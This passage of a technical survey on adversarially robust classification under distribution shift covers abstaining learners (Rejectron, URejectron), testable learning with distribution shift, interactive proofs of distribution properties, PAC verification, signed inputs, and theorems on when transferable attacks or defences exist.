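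Apart from the logarithm, these limits shrink as √(d/n), much more slowly than the d/n of ordinary learning. For some hypothesis classes no learner can do better. In the proof, P is uniform over the integers from 1 to 8n, and Q is uniform over the first k of them. The true rule gives label 1 to exactly d integers, all among the first k. The training sample misses most of those k integers, and the learner has to decide what to do with the ones it missed:

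- If it abstains on them, it gives up about k/8n of P.
- If it labels them all 0, it errs on about d/k of Q.

At k = √(8dn), both rates are √(d/8n), so the learner faces the same rate either way. For d = 1 and n = 10,000, Q covers 283 of 80,000 integers and each rate is about 0.35%. After allowing for the integers the learner has seen, the proof shows that the expected sum of the two rates is at least ½ · √(d/32n), or 0.09%. Rejectron's upper bound on the same sum is 28%. The bounds establish how fast the rates fall as n grows, but in this example they differ by a factor of about 300.

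The rate is slow because the attacker can send any input. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines abstention with unlabelled test inputs against an attacker who can move each input only a limited distance. It achieves an error of roughly d · log(n)/n if some rule in the class stays correct under changes of up to two thirds of that distance. However, the procedure may find no classifier that meets its conditions, in which case it gives no guarantee.

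### A version without labels

A variant called URejectron chooses S without using the training labels. It searches for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. Its limits on errors and abstentions are the same as Rejectron's for an attacked batch, because the true rule and h are one such pair. A defender can combine S with any classifier from the class that fits the training data, and can use it for tasks with more than two labels.

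The search over pairs is harder, and the learner may abstain more than it needs to. In the example worked by hand, thresholds of 0.41 and 0.60 agree on all ten training inputs but disagree on test inputs 3 to 8, so URejectron abstains on six inputs, while Rejectron abstained on four. URejectron would also abstain on a batch of inputs at 0.80, because thresholds of 0.78 and 0.85 agree on the training inputs but disagree at 0.80. It would do so even though the training labels establish that 0.80 has label 1.

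### Tests on handwriting and traffic signs

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the simplest form of URejectron on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. In the first set, the other half imitated a spammer. For each letter, the attacker took the first image the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. In the second set, the other half was capital letters.

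The learner ran only one round. It trained a model to tell training images from test images, then abstained on the test images that looked least like training images. The letter classifier was either a random forest, which combines many decision trees and misclassified 3.6% of non-adversarial letters, or a small neural network, which misclassified 1.3%. With a suitable cut-off, the learner rarely abstained on non-adversarial letters and made few errors on the test images it classified.

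For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from non-adversarial data alone. Its error rate was 0.8% on the capital letters and 77% on the spammer's test set. A method that fixes its abstention rule before seeing the test inputs cannot detect that one image is repeated many times. Montasser adds a test on digits, in which the learner must tell even from odd after training only on 0 to 5. URejectron mostly abstained on the digits 6 to 9.

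These attacks are easy to spot because the spammer sends thousands of near-identical images and makes no effort to hide the repetition. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tested URejectron on a harder problem, using a larger network and photographs of traffic signs. Half the test images were normal and half carried small adversarial changes. URejectron worked as expected against changes made by projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, it accepted altered images that were very close to the originals, which caused many errors. A follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021), reports that without abstention the underlying classifier's accuracy was 3.66% under projected gradient descent and 0% under Carlini-Wagner, so avoiding errors on altered images depended almost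 entirely on the selector rejecting them.

The failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because a single trained distinguisher is a shortcut for the full search over pairs of rules and isn't guaranteed to find the pair that exposes the attack. But it does mean the guarantee has not carried over to deep networks. Palumbo and colleagues also describe the method's performance there as low under strong attacks. Their own method for small changes reached 73.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result. This measure counts abstaining on an altered image as a success.

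### Accepting or rejecting the whole source

A PQ learner decides separately for each test input whether to classify it or abstain. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a shift is harmful, and gives one verdict on the whole test distribution. A learner in testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) also judges the whole distribution. Klivans and colleagues define TDS learning by the soundness and completeness conditions set out earlier, so the learner either rejects Q or accepts it and returns a classifier.

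For arbitrary P the two tasks are equally hard up to polynomial factors, as Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Most TDS algorithms, however, assume that P has a convenient known form, such as a Gaussian. One of them works through the disagreement region:

1. Fit h to enough labelled data that the true rule must lie very close to it, as measured on P.
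2. Find the region where rules that close to h disagree with one another. With enough data, P gives this region a probability of at most ε/2.
3. Accept if only a small share of the test inputs, about ε, falls in the region. Otherwise reject.

Suppose the learner has narrowed the true threshold to between 0.49 and 0.51. It accepts any batch that has few inputs in this range, wherever the other inputs lie.

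For other classes of rules, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates. The learner rejects if any moment of the test inputs, up to a chosen degree, is far from the corresponding moment of P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts labels from the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the moments match, its average is nearly the same on the test inputs as on P. If polynomials just above and just below the true rule are close together on P, they are therefore also close on the test inputs, so a polynomial that fits the true rule well on P also fits it well on the test inputs.

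### What acceptance certifies

Acceptance certifies that the returned classifier disagrees with the true rule on at most a fraction ε of Q. This certificate may be wrong with probability δ.

A source can pass this test and still be very different from P. The threshold learner would accept the earlier batch of one easy input repeated a thousand times. For the moment test, let P be the standard Gaussian on the line, and let Q give 0 with probability 2/3 and each of √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6. P and Q have the same moments up to the fifth, although Q produces only three values and the total variation distance between them is 1. For any degree the learner chooses, some distribution on finitely many points matches the Gaussian's moments up to that degree.

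Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that an answer stays correct when an input changes slightly. Suppose the true threshold is 0.50, the learner returns 0.505, and every test input equals 0.52. The learner accepts and classifies every input correctly, but an attacker can then cause an error by moving an input by 0.018, to 0.502. A norm-ball certificate covers changes to a single input, whatever its source. A TDS certificate covers inputs from one fixed source, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who behaves honestly while the learner collects its sample and then switches to another source. Because ε limits only the overall error rate on Q, the permitted errors may all fall on the inputs that matter most to the attacker.

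### If no rule fits perfectly

Both kinds of learner require the hypothesis class to contain the true rule. Real labels seldom meet this requirement, and PQ learning degrades quickly when they don't. Suppose the best rule in the class mislabels up to a fraction η of examples, in both training and testing, and the learner is given η. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee error and abstention rates that sum to less than √(η/8).

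In their example with η = 1%, fourteen rare inputs each have probability 0.5% under P, and the training data label all of them 0. The attacker's source Q is uniform over these fourteen, and one of them, which the learner cannot identify, has label 1 at test time. If the learner abstains on all fourteen, it leaves 7% of P unanswered, and if it answers 0 on all of them, it errs on 7% of Q. Rejectron's guarantee is far weaker, since even with unlimited data it allows errors on 30% of Q and abstention on 57% of P.

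Random mistakes in the training labels do less damage. If each label is wrong with a probability below one half, the learner can use extra data to recover the true labels and then run Rejectron as before, but the number of extra inputs grows with n². For TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues raise the error limit from ε to ε plus a constant multiple of λ, the lowest combined training and test error of any one rule. They prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The assumption is even harder to drop when an attacker picks inputs one by one. In that case, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* points out, there is no test distribution, and only a shared rule connects the test labels to the training labels.

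### Waiting for the test inputs

The learner needs a batch of test inputs before it can choose S, but many systems have to answer immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that a late check is still useful. An image filter can answer immediately and run the comparison every night, so that staff can block the images it flags. A hospital can still learn something from finding a cluster of odd lung scans weeks later. Privacy rules can also make unlabelled inputs the only option. For example, a platform may have labels for public messages but not be allowed to label private ones.

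A defender who expects k kinds of attack, and has unlabelled samples of each, can run a PQ learner on an equal mixture of P and the k attack sources. This gives one selector that works against every source in the mixture. The learner's target error must be k + 1 times smaller, which takes more data. This method does not protect against a source that nobody has sampled, and inputs that arrive one at a time need a different kind of learner.

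### Forced abstention

An attacker who can't cause errors may settle for causing abstentions. In the run by hand, four inputs were enough to make the learner abstain on every input between 0.41 and 0.50, including those from honest users. The limit on rej_P restricts this damage, since no attack can push more than a small share of honest inputs out of S. But that share is averaged over all of P, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstentions may fall mainly on groups that the training data underrepresents. They advise against PQ learning for tasks such as guessing gender from photographs of faces, and recommend that developers collect more varied data instead.

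TDS learning is more exposed, because the learner accepts or rejects the whole batch. Suppose the threshold learner rejects any batch with more than 5% of its inputs in the uncertain strip. An attacker who contributes 6% of the inputs, all in that strip, causes the learner to reject the other 94% too. A tolerant TDS learner must accept any Q within total variation distance θ of P, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a PQ learner can be used to build one. An attacker would then have to supply more than a share θ of the inputs to be sure of getting the batch rejected.

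## Third view: make the supplier of inputs prove where they came from

A learner that compares test inputs with training data has to find every difference by itself. A supplier who knows more about the inputs could help, but the supplier may also be the attacker. Interactive proofs are designed for this situation, in which a verifier with few resources questions a powerful prover who may lie. Here, completeness requires the verifier to accept true claims from an honest prover, and soundness requires it to reject claims that are far from the truth, whatever the prover answers.

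*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced such proofs for claims about an unknown distribution D, which may be either P or Q. The verifier can draw a few samples from D, and the prover knows D completely.

### Catching a lie with a hidden coin

Suppose D produces whole numbers, and the prover claims that no two of the numbers it can produce are consecutive. The verifier draws a number from D, secretly tosses a coin and adds 1 if it lands heads. It then sends the result to the prover and asks whether it added 1. If D produces only even numbers, the prover can always tell, because the result is odd exactly when the verifier added 1. But if D produces 6 and 7 equally often, a 7 may be an original 7 or a 6 with 1 added, and the prover can only guess. A lying prover has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten such guesses right.

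The verifier needs only a few samples, no matter how many different numbers D can produce, while a tester without a prover needs about the square root of that number. This advantage depends on the verifier keeping its coin tosses secret. Chiesa and Gur prove that if the verifier reveals them, the number of samples it draws times the number of bits it exchanges with the prover must be at least roughly the number of samples a tester needs alone.

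A verifier can also use a hidden coin flip to check a claim that two distributions differ. The coin decides which distribution the verifier samples from, and the prover has to say which one it was. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, point out that this lets a verifier check that a distribution D is far from uniform with a single sample. Checking that D is close to uniform takes at least about √N samples, where N is the number of possible items. A supplier of test inputs has to make the harder kind of claim, that its inputs are close to honest data.

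### From nearly N samples to √N

Most work has focused on three quantities: the support size (the number of items D can produce), the entropy (how unpredictable a draw is), and the distance from uniform. Estimating any of them without a prover takes about N/log N samples. With a prover, Herman and Rothblum need only about √N, up to logarithmic factors. For a million items, that is roughly 1,000 samples instead of 72,000, ignoring constants and those factors.

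No protocol can do much better. Suppose D is uniform either over all N items or over an unknown half of them. Until some item appears twice, the verifier's samples look the same in both cases, and a repeat becomes likely only after about √N draws.

Chiesa and Gur had already reduced the number of samples to √N with a written proof. The prover sends a complete description of D, and the verifier tests whether its samples fit, but it has to read all of the description's roughly N entries. For the claim that D is uniform, a written proof saves no samples, because the claim is already a complete description. Herman and Rothblum's 2022 protocol also reduced the total length of the messages and the verifier's running time to about √N, but an honest prover needed more than polynomial time. Their next protocol, in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum,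 2023), reduced the prover's time to about N.

### One protocol step by step

In the 2023 protocol, the verifier first deals on its own with any item more probable than about 1/√N, since such items soon show up repeatedly. For the rest, it does the following:

1. For each entry in a list, toss a secret coin. On heads, draw an item from D. On tails, pick one of the N items uniformly at random.
2. Send the list to the prover, who tags each item with its approximate probability under D or marks it as impossible.
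3. Run a count check. Reject if any item drawn from D carries the mark "impossible". If items tagged p make up a share v of the draws from D, there should be v/p such items in total, so about a share v/(pN) of the uniform picks should carry that tag.
4. Run a repeat check. Draw a fresh sample from D and count how often it repeats the earlier draws under each tag. Reject if the count does not fit the tag.

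Suppose N is a million. D gives half its probability to 100,000 common items and half to 300,000 rarer ones, so a common item has probability 1/200,000 and a rarer one 1/600,000. The prover falsely claims that D is uniform over S items. The list holds about 10,000 draws from D and 10,000 uniform picks, and the fresh sample holds another 10,000 draws.

If the prover chooses S = 400,000, the true support size, it passes the count check. The repeat check should then find about 10,000 × 10,000 / 400,000 = 250 repeats. It finds about 333 because the common items come up more often, so the verifier rejects.

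If the prover chooses S = 300,000, the expected number of repeats is 333 and the repeat check passes. But then only 3,000 of the uniform picks should be items that D can produce, and about 4,000 are. So the prover has to mark about 1,000 of them as impossible without knowing which entries are uniform picks. Even a rarer item on the list came from D with probability 5/8, and one false mark on a draw from D causes rejection. The chance that ten false marks all miss the draws from D is about 1 in 18,000.

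The same argument works for any set of tags. Among draws from D with a given tag, the repeat check tests the average probability of the items, and the count check tests the average of 1 divided by each item's probability. In the example, these averages are 1/300,000 and 400,000. The two averages are reciprocals only if all the items under the tag are equally probable, so a prover can pass both checks only with tags that are nearly right. The verifier can then use the tags to work out the support size, the entropy and the distance from uniform.

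Support size, entropy and distance from uniform are label-invariant, meaning they stay the same if the items are renamed, but closeness to the honest distribution is not label-invariant. Suppose the honest distribution P is uniform over half of all possible images and Q is uniform over the other half. P and Q match on all three quantities but have no image in common. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) goes beyond label-invariant properties, under the cryptographic assumption that the prover cannot find two inputs with the same hash. Herman and Rothblum's method requires a way to judge the property from a full description of the distribution. A defender who knows P only through samples cannot judge closeness to P this way.

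### Proofs about a learned rule

A defender may care more about errors than about the shape of a distribution. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. The prover offers a rule and claims that its error rate on D is within ε of the lowest error rate of any rule in the hypothesis class. With high probability, the verifier must either output a rule that meets this bound or reject. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy.

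The buyer can check the 80% accuracy on about 1/ε² labelled samples, a number that doesn't depend on the hypothesis class. If some rule in the class is known to make no errors, nothing else needs checking. Otherwise the buyer must also find out whether another rule in the class would do much better. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not answer that question, because a correct run on skewed data can still produce a poor model.

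For threshold rules, the seller can send a "certificate of loss". Suppose 8% of D has inputs below 0.4 with label 1, and another 8% has inputs above 0.6 with label 0. A threshold of 0.4 or more mislabels all the low inputs, and a threshold below 0.4 mislabels all the high ones, so every threshold errs on at least 8% of D. The buyer confirms the two percentages on a small sample. If the seller's rule errs on 9%, no other threshold beats it by more than one percentage point.

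Goldwasser and colleagues extend this certificate to rules made of d thresholds side by side. Verifying such a rule takes about √d samples, while learning one takes about d, but the verified error rate may be up to twice the best possible, plus ε. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that verification takes at least about √d/ε² samples for every class of VC dimension d. For some classes, it takes about as many samples as learning. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* links PAC verification to tests that check for only a limited set of differences.

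### Certificates for other users, and private samples

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who takes part. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces the interaction with a certificate that a developer publishes once. Many training methods use answers to a series of k questions about the data, such as what the average slope of the error is at the current settings. Each question depends on the earlier answers. The certificate lists the answers. A user reruns the method with these answers, which fixes all k questions in advance, and then checks every answer on a sample of their own data.

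Because the k questions no longer depend on the user's sample, that sample needs to grow only with log k, while the best training methods need data that grows with √k. For 10,000 questions, log k is about 9 and √k is 100. The user saves data but not computation, because they have to rerun the method. If the user accepts, the model is valid for the user's distribution, even if the developer trained it on a different one. However, acceptance is guaranteed only when the two distributions are equal.

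The protocol with tags also raises a privacy problem, because the verifier hands about half of its samples to a prover it doesn't trust, and those samples might be patients' scans. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) studies what a verifier can still check under differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the factor by which adding or removing one sample can change the probability of any message or verdict, apart from a tiny allowance.

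Strong privacy removes the advantage of secret coins. Suppose the verifier has s samples, and one person's data can change the probability of a message by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/√s. Du and colleagues show that any protocol with one question and one answer then has an equally efficient version without secrets. The verifier's message depends so little on its particular sample that a prover who knows D can largely predict it. Secret coins help again if the permitted factor grows as a power of s. But at a factor of s, one person's data in a sample of 10,000 could make a message 10,000 times as likely, which would give that person almost no privacy.

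A verifier that keeps no secrets from the prover can use a protocol from *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024), which takes about N^(2/3) samples. For a million items, that is 10,000 samples, compared with 1,000 when the verifier can keep secrets. Du and colleagues adapt the protocol to differential privacy with moderate overhead. In November 2026 they withdrew earlier claims about private proofs that are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

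### What such proofs could do against altered inputs

No published work seems to apply these proofs to inputs that an attacker chooses at test time. We can only infer their value there from the protocols' assumptions, some of which fit the problem badly.

Several parties could act as the prover. Herman and Rothblum have in mind a data server that has studied the distribution, and Goldwasser and colleagues a company that sells models. The natural prover for defending against altered inputs is whoever supplies the inputs, such as a platform that forwards its users' images. An honest prover in the tagging protocol needs about N samples to learn the probabilities, so someone who sends a single email could not be the prover. The attackers in the fourth view don't prove anything either, and only send inputs for the defender to judge.

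The protocols assume that the verifier draws its own samples from D. If the supplier acts as prover and also delivers those samples, it can recognise them in the list and knows that the verifier added the rest, so the coin is no longer hidden. In the example with a million items, the supplier could mark 1,000 uniform picks as impossible without risk, and its false claim of 300,000 items would pass both checks. The verifier therefore needs independent access to the source. A hospital, for instance, could collect scans directly from the machines.

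Even with such access, the proof covers only the distribution that the verifier sampled, and the supplier can still draw later inputs from a different one. The errors-only attacker could let the verifier sample P freely, pass every check, and then, without invalidating the proof about P, forward only the inputs that the model gets wrong.

The verifier could close this gap by demanding the whole batch before the proof begins. But it would then have every input and could compute the batch's support size or entropy itself. It would still not know P or the true labels.

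PAC verification concerns labels, and a defender could in principle apply it to Q. But a defender who can label a random part of the batch can estimate the error rate directly, and about 400 labels give it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. A prover would add only the assurance that no other rule in the class does much better. Ngo and Kim's certificate comes closest to what a defender needs, because it lets a user check a model on data unlike the developer's. It too applies to a distribution that the user can sample, not to inputs that an attacker picks afterwards.

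A third party with a large store of honest data might be a more useful prover, because it could prove facts about the distribution P. Herman and Rothblum suggest that samples with verified probabilities may help in testing pairs of distributions. For example, if a defender learned that an image has a probability of one in a million under P, a thousand copies of it in one batch would be strong evidence that the batch didn't come from P. But the protocol guarantees the probability tags only in aggregate, for samples drawn from D, and not for an input that an attacker selected.

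The protocol would also be impractical for images. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the square root of that number is 2^392, or about 10^118. A defender would first have to group the images into a small number of categories, and an attacker could then change anything about an image that doesn't affect its category.

### Signed inputs

A digital signature lets a defender authenticate inputs one at a time, without estimating a distribution. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from the input, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody with realistic computing power can produce a valid signature for a new input.

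Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, build this into a classification task. In the simplest version, the source signs every input, and the classifier rejects any input with an invalid signature and labels the rest as usual. An attacker who alters a signed input would have to forge a new signature, and changing only the signature leaves the content and its label the same, so the error rate under attack stays at the ordinary error rate. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every signature until one fits, and would then succeed as often as if there were no signatures. Unlike a norm-ball certificate, this version protects against changes of any size.

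The version that Garg and colleagues analyse in full is weaker in this respect. They want the learner to receive only samples, so each input carries its own newly generated public key. An attacker could replace that key with their own and sign the altered input. To prevent this, the source encodes the key with an error-correcting code, so an attacker must change a large share of the input's bits to replace it. The guarantee therefore again depends on a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, and a spammer who can send anything can pass by generating their own key. A defender who obtains the signer's public key in advance avoids this problem.

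Garg and colleagues also construct a task for classifiers that must always answer. Attackers with limited computing power almost never cause an error on this task, while attackers with unlimited computing power cause errors about half the time. The paper presents both constructions as proof that such tasks exist, and leaves open whether practical tasks such as image classification can also benefit.

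A signature proves where an input came from but doesn't restrict what it contains. If a camera signs each photograph as it takes it, nobody can change the pixels without detection, but an attacker can hold a misleading printed picture in front of the lens and the camera will sign the result. A spammer with a valid email account can also sign a message containing an explicit image under a coloured rectangle. Signatures can also reduce completeness, because if an honest user crops or compresses a photograph, the signature no longer matches and the classifier rejects it.

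If every honest input carries a signature, the errors-only attacker can forward just the 1% that the model gets wrong, without forging anything. The signer can reveal this selection by including a running number in each signed input, because 99 of every 100 numbers would then be missing. The numbers don't help if the attacker controls the signing device, since the attacker can then choose what it signs and in what order.

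## Fourth view: some attacks cannot be told from honest data

Digital signatures protect a classifier because attackers lack the computing power to forge them. But the defender's computing power is also limited, so an attacker's inputs may differ greatly from honest ones and still pass every test the defender can run.

### A guessing game

Cryptographers define such hidden differences with a guessing game, which *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) applies to test inputs. A sender tosses a fair coin, draws an input from P on heads or Q on tails, and shows it to a distinguisher, which guesses the source. Blind guessing wins half the time, so a distinguisher that wins with probability ½ + γ has an advantage of γ. A distinguisher's size is the number of logic gates in the circuit that computes its guess, which roughly matches its running time. P and Q are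 γ-indistinguishable for size S if no distinguisher of size S has an advantage above γ.

A distinguisher of unlimited size can reach an advantage of half the total variation distance. It would therefore win 99.5% of games against the errors-only attacker, whose source lies at distance 0.99 from P. Smaller distinguishers can do far worse. For example, encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 have no value in common, since otherwise the receiver could not decrypt them, so the distance between the two is 1. But if the encryption is secure, no distinguisher with realistic computing power can win noticeably more than half the games without the key.

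### Publishing a model and waiting for the attack

The 2024 paper models attack and defence as a protocol between two parties of limited size. Both know the kind of task and can draw labelled honest samples, but neither knows P or the true rule.

1. The defender trains a model and publishes it in full.
2. The attacker studies the model and sends a batch of inputs.
3. The defender lets the model answer, or flags the batch as an attack.

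The defender must publish a model with an error rate of at most ε on P, and must rarely flag an honest batch. The defender must also flag any batch from an attacker of the permitted size on which the model's error rate exceeds 7ε.

In a transferable attack, the attacker sends a batch of inputs without seeing any model. Every defender of the permitted size then answers more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs incorrectly and cannot distinguish the batch from honest data.

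A watermark is a weakness that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. The owner later sends inputs that trigger it. Someone who copied the model and has few resources gets more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs wrong and cannot recognise them as a test, but someone with enough resources to train a separate model answers them well.

Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the three. For a size S, the possibilities are:

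- a watermark by a party of size S that works against parties somewhat below √S,
- a defence of size about S against attackers somewhat below √S,
- a transferable attack by a party of size S on defenders of size S.

Their resulting rule of thumb is that a defender who expects attackers with a budget of T should use a budget of about T², which is enough whenever a defence exists. If a defence with that budget fails, the task probably has a transferable attack.

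### Simple classes have a defence

The 2024 paper also states that tasks with bounded VC dimension have a defence against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. Gluch and colleagues describe this defence for thresholds in their October 2026 paper on transferable attacks. The defender flags every input that thresholds fitting the training data would label differently, just as the robustly-reliable learner abstains on those inputs.

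Suppose honest inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest training input with label 0 is 0.449, and the smallest with label 1 is 0.453. The defender flags inputs in the gap between these two values, which contains about 0.4% of honest inputs. All the model's errors lie in this gap, so if the model errs on 30% of an attacker's inputs, the defender flags at least that 30%.

For richer classes such as intervals, this rule can flag almost everything, so the defender has to judge inputs in batches, as in PQ learning.

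### Attack or defence

In the 2026 paper, Gluch and colleagues show that classification tasks do not need the watermark option. If circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task, at least one of two things exists:

- a transferable attack by a party of size about S on all defenders well below √S,
- a defence of size about S against all attackers well below √S.

Showing that no transferable attack exists does not by itself show that a defence exists, because a defence must be a single defender that withstands every attack. If there is no transferable attack, then for each attack there is a defender that withstands it, but it may be a different defender each time.

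The 2026 paper also defines a defence differently. For each attacker, either the model must make few errors, or the defender must flag the attacker's inputs at a different rate from honest ones. The definition doesn't limit how often the defender flags honest inputs, so a defence need not be complete, as a PQ learner must be. The defender must also fix its rule before it sees the test batch.

The guarantee for the defence is much weaker than the one for the attack. If a task that small circuits can learn to an error of 1% has the transferable attack, every small defender errs on at least 10% of the attacker's inputs, and its flag rates on those inputs and on honest inputs differ by at most one percentage point. The 2024 theorem, adjusted to give the same 10%, allows a difference of 80 points. If the task has the defence instead, the model errs on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or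 the two flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. A defender who flags about half of all inputs would need on the order of 100 million inputs to detect a difference that small.

### Why one of the two must exist

The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose there are only two attacks and two defenders, and each attack fools a different defender, so neither attack transfers. An attacker who tosses a coin to choose between them still fools either defender half the time, so the random mixture transfers.

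In the full game, the players choose among all attackers and all defenders of size just below √S. Each defender labels an input and decides whether to flag it. Its score is a suitably weighted sum of the probability that the label is correct and the difference between its flag rates on attacked and honest inputs. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the game has a value v. Some mixture of attackers keeps every defender's score at or below v, and some mixture of defenders scores at least v against every attacker.

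The best mixture might contain a huge number of circuits, but Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that an equal mixture of k circuits does nearly as well, where k grows with the logarithm of the number of circuits the opponent can choose from. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits of size s, so k is roughly s log s. A party that can run any one of k circuits of size s needs about s² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors, which explains the quadratic gap.

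If v is low, the mixture of attackers is a transferable attack. If v is high, the defender has a good mixture but still has to publish a fixed model. It publishes an ordinary trained model f and tosses a secret coin:

- On heads, it flags an input if the mixture flags it.
- On tails, it flags an input if the mixture's label differs from f's.

Suppose an attacker makes f err often, and the mixture's own flags do not reveal the attack. The mixture's high score must then come from correct labels, so the mixture often disagrees with f on the attacker's inputs. On honest inputs both are mostly right and therefore mostly agree, so the higher rate of disagreement on the attacker's inputs reveals the attack.

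Unlike the attacker in this protocol, the attackers in the game have not seen f, but they can train a copy of it by the same procedure if the training fits within their circuit size. The theorem therefore requires that circuits somewhat smaller than √S can learn the task.

### An attack hidden by public-key encryption

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Gluch and colleagues use it to build a task with a transferable attack. Each input consists of the public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, which is the true label. In honest inputs the two bits are equal, so a model that returns the visible bit is always right on them.

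The attacker copies the public key from an honest input and then chooses the two bits independently at random.

| Visible bit | Encrypted bit (true label) | Share of honest inputs | Share of attacker's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |

Half of the attacker's inputs lie outside the support of P, and the total variation distance is 0.5. Anyone with the secret key would see the mismatched bits at once. A defender without the key cannot label the inputs better than a coin toss, because doing so would mean partly decrypting the message. It also cannot flag mismatched inputs more often than matched ones, because that would let it tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. Larger batches don't help, as long as their size is polynomial in the input length.

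An attacker who only wants to defeat accurate models can go further and send only mismatched inputs, whose distribution is at distance 1 from P. A small model that is accurate on honest inputs returns the visible bit for almost all of them. It must do nearly the same on mismatched inputs, because otherwise its outputs could be used to tell the two kinds of input apart, so it gets almost all the mismatched inputs wrong.

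This task also shows that the VC dimension d does not account for computation. If the two keys have k bits in total, there are at most 2^k possible labelling rules, so d is at most k. A defender with unlimited computing power could find a rule that fits the data and use it to check the encrypted bits, but a realistic defender could not. A bounded VC dimension therefore yields a computationally feasible defence only if the defender can also search the class of rules efficiently.

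The same trick works on any binary classification task. For example, if the task is to tell cats from dogs, each honest photograph can have an encrypted 0 attached. The true label is the animal in the photograph if the encrypted bit is 0, and the other animal if it is 1. Honest photographs therefore keep their original labels, and the new task is learnable exactly when the original one is. If an attacker attaches an encrypted random bit instead, no small defender can do better than guess the label.

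### Why such attacks need hard problems

A transferable attack cannot be close to P in total variation distance. A model with error ε on honest inputs errs on more than 2ε of the attack inputs, so its probability of error differs by more than ε between P and Q. Small defenders cannot use these errors to detect the attack, because they would need to know the true labels.

Głuch and colleagues proved in 2024 that every such attack supplies two distributions that are easy to sample, far apart, and indistinguishable for small circuits, which is a basic ingredient of cryptography. Their proof covers only attackers no larger than the defenders they fool, so it leaves open whether an attacker with the square of the defender's resources needs cryptography too. Such pairs of distributions are normally enough to build a pseudorandom generator, but it is unclear whether these are, because sampling them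 requires access to the task's data.

In the 2024 paper's own example, the attacker has fewer resources than the defenders. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the inputs and their labels arrive encrypted, in a form that lets anyone compute on them without decrypting them (fully homomorphic encryption). The attack works as follows for ε = 0.01:

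1. The attacker learns the line to within an error of about 1%, which takes on the order of 1/ε = 100 samples.
2. It picks a random point in the narrow strip around its estimated line and encrypts it.
3. It sends this point half the time and an honest unencrypted point otherwise, so the mix of encrypted and unencrypted inputs looks normal.

A defender with up to about 1/ε² = 10,000 units of computation still has an error of at least roughly 0.1%. All of this error lies near the line, in the strip the attacker samples, so the defender gets about a tenth of the encrypted points wrong, or 5% of all the attacker's inputs. Encryption hides how close the encrypted points are to the line. A label can be encrypted in many ways, so each encrypted input has many valid answers. The example therefore falls outside the three-way theorem, which covers classification.

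### Computing after the input arrives

In a generative task, such as writing a summary, an input can have many valid answers. The secret-coin defence then fails, because a disagreement between two answers no longer signals an error. Gluch and colleagues show that on some of these tasks a defender does better by computing more after it has seen the input, which they call an active defence.

The first example uses a long calculation that nobody can shorten by running parts of it in parallel. An input at level ℓ contains the state of the calculation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is any state at level ℓ + √ℓ or higher with such a proof. More than 99.9% of honest inputs are at level 10 or below, and half of all honest inputs are encrypted to hide their level.

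Suppose the defender can run about a million steps of training. It can store states up to roughly level one million and publish a model that returns them, and this model will answer practically every honest input. The attacker starts at a low level and feeds the model's answers back to it as new inputs. Each answer raises the current level ℓ by at least √ℓ, so about 2,000 calls would take it past a million. The model cannot supply states that nobody has computed, so it fails at some point along the way. The attacker can detect this failure even on encrypted inputs, because honest samples come with some decryption keys that it can use for testing.

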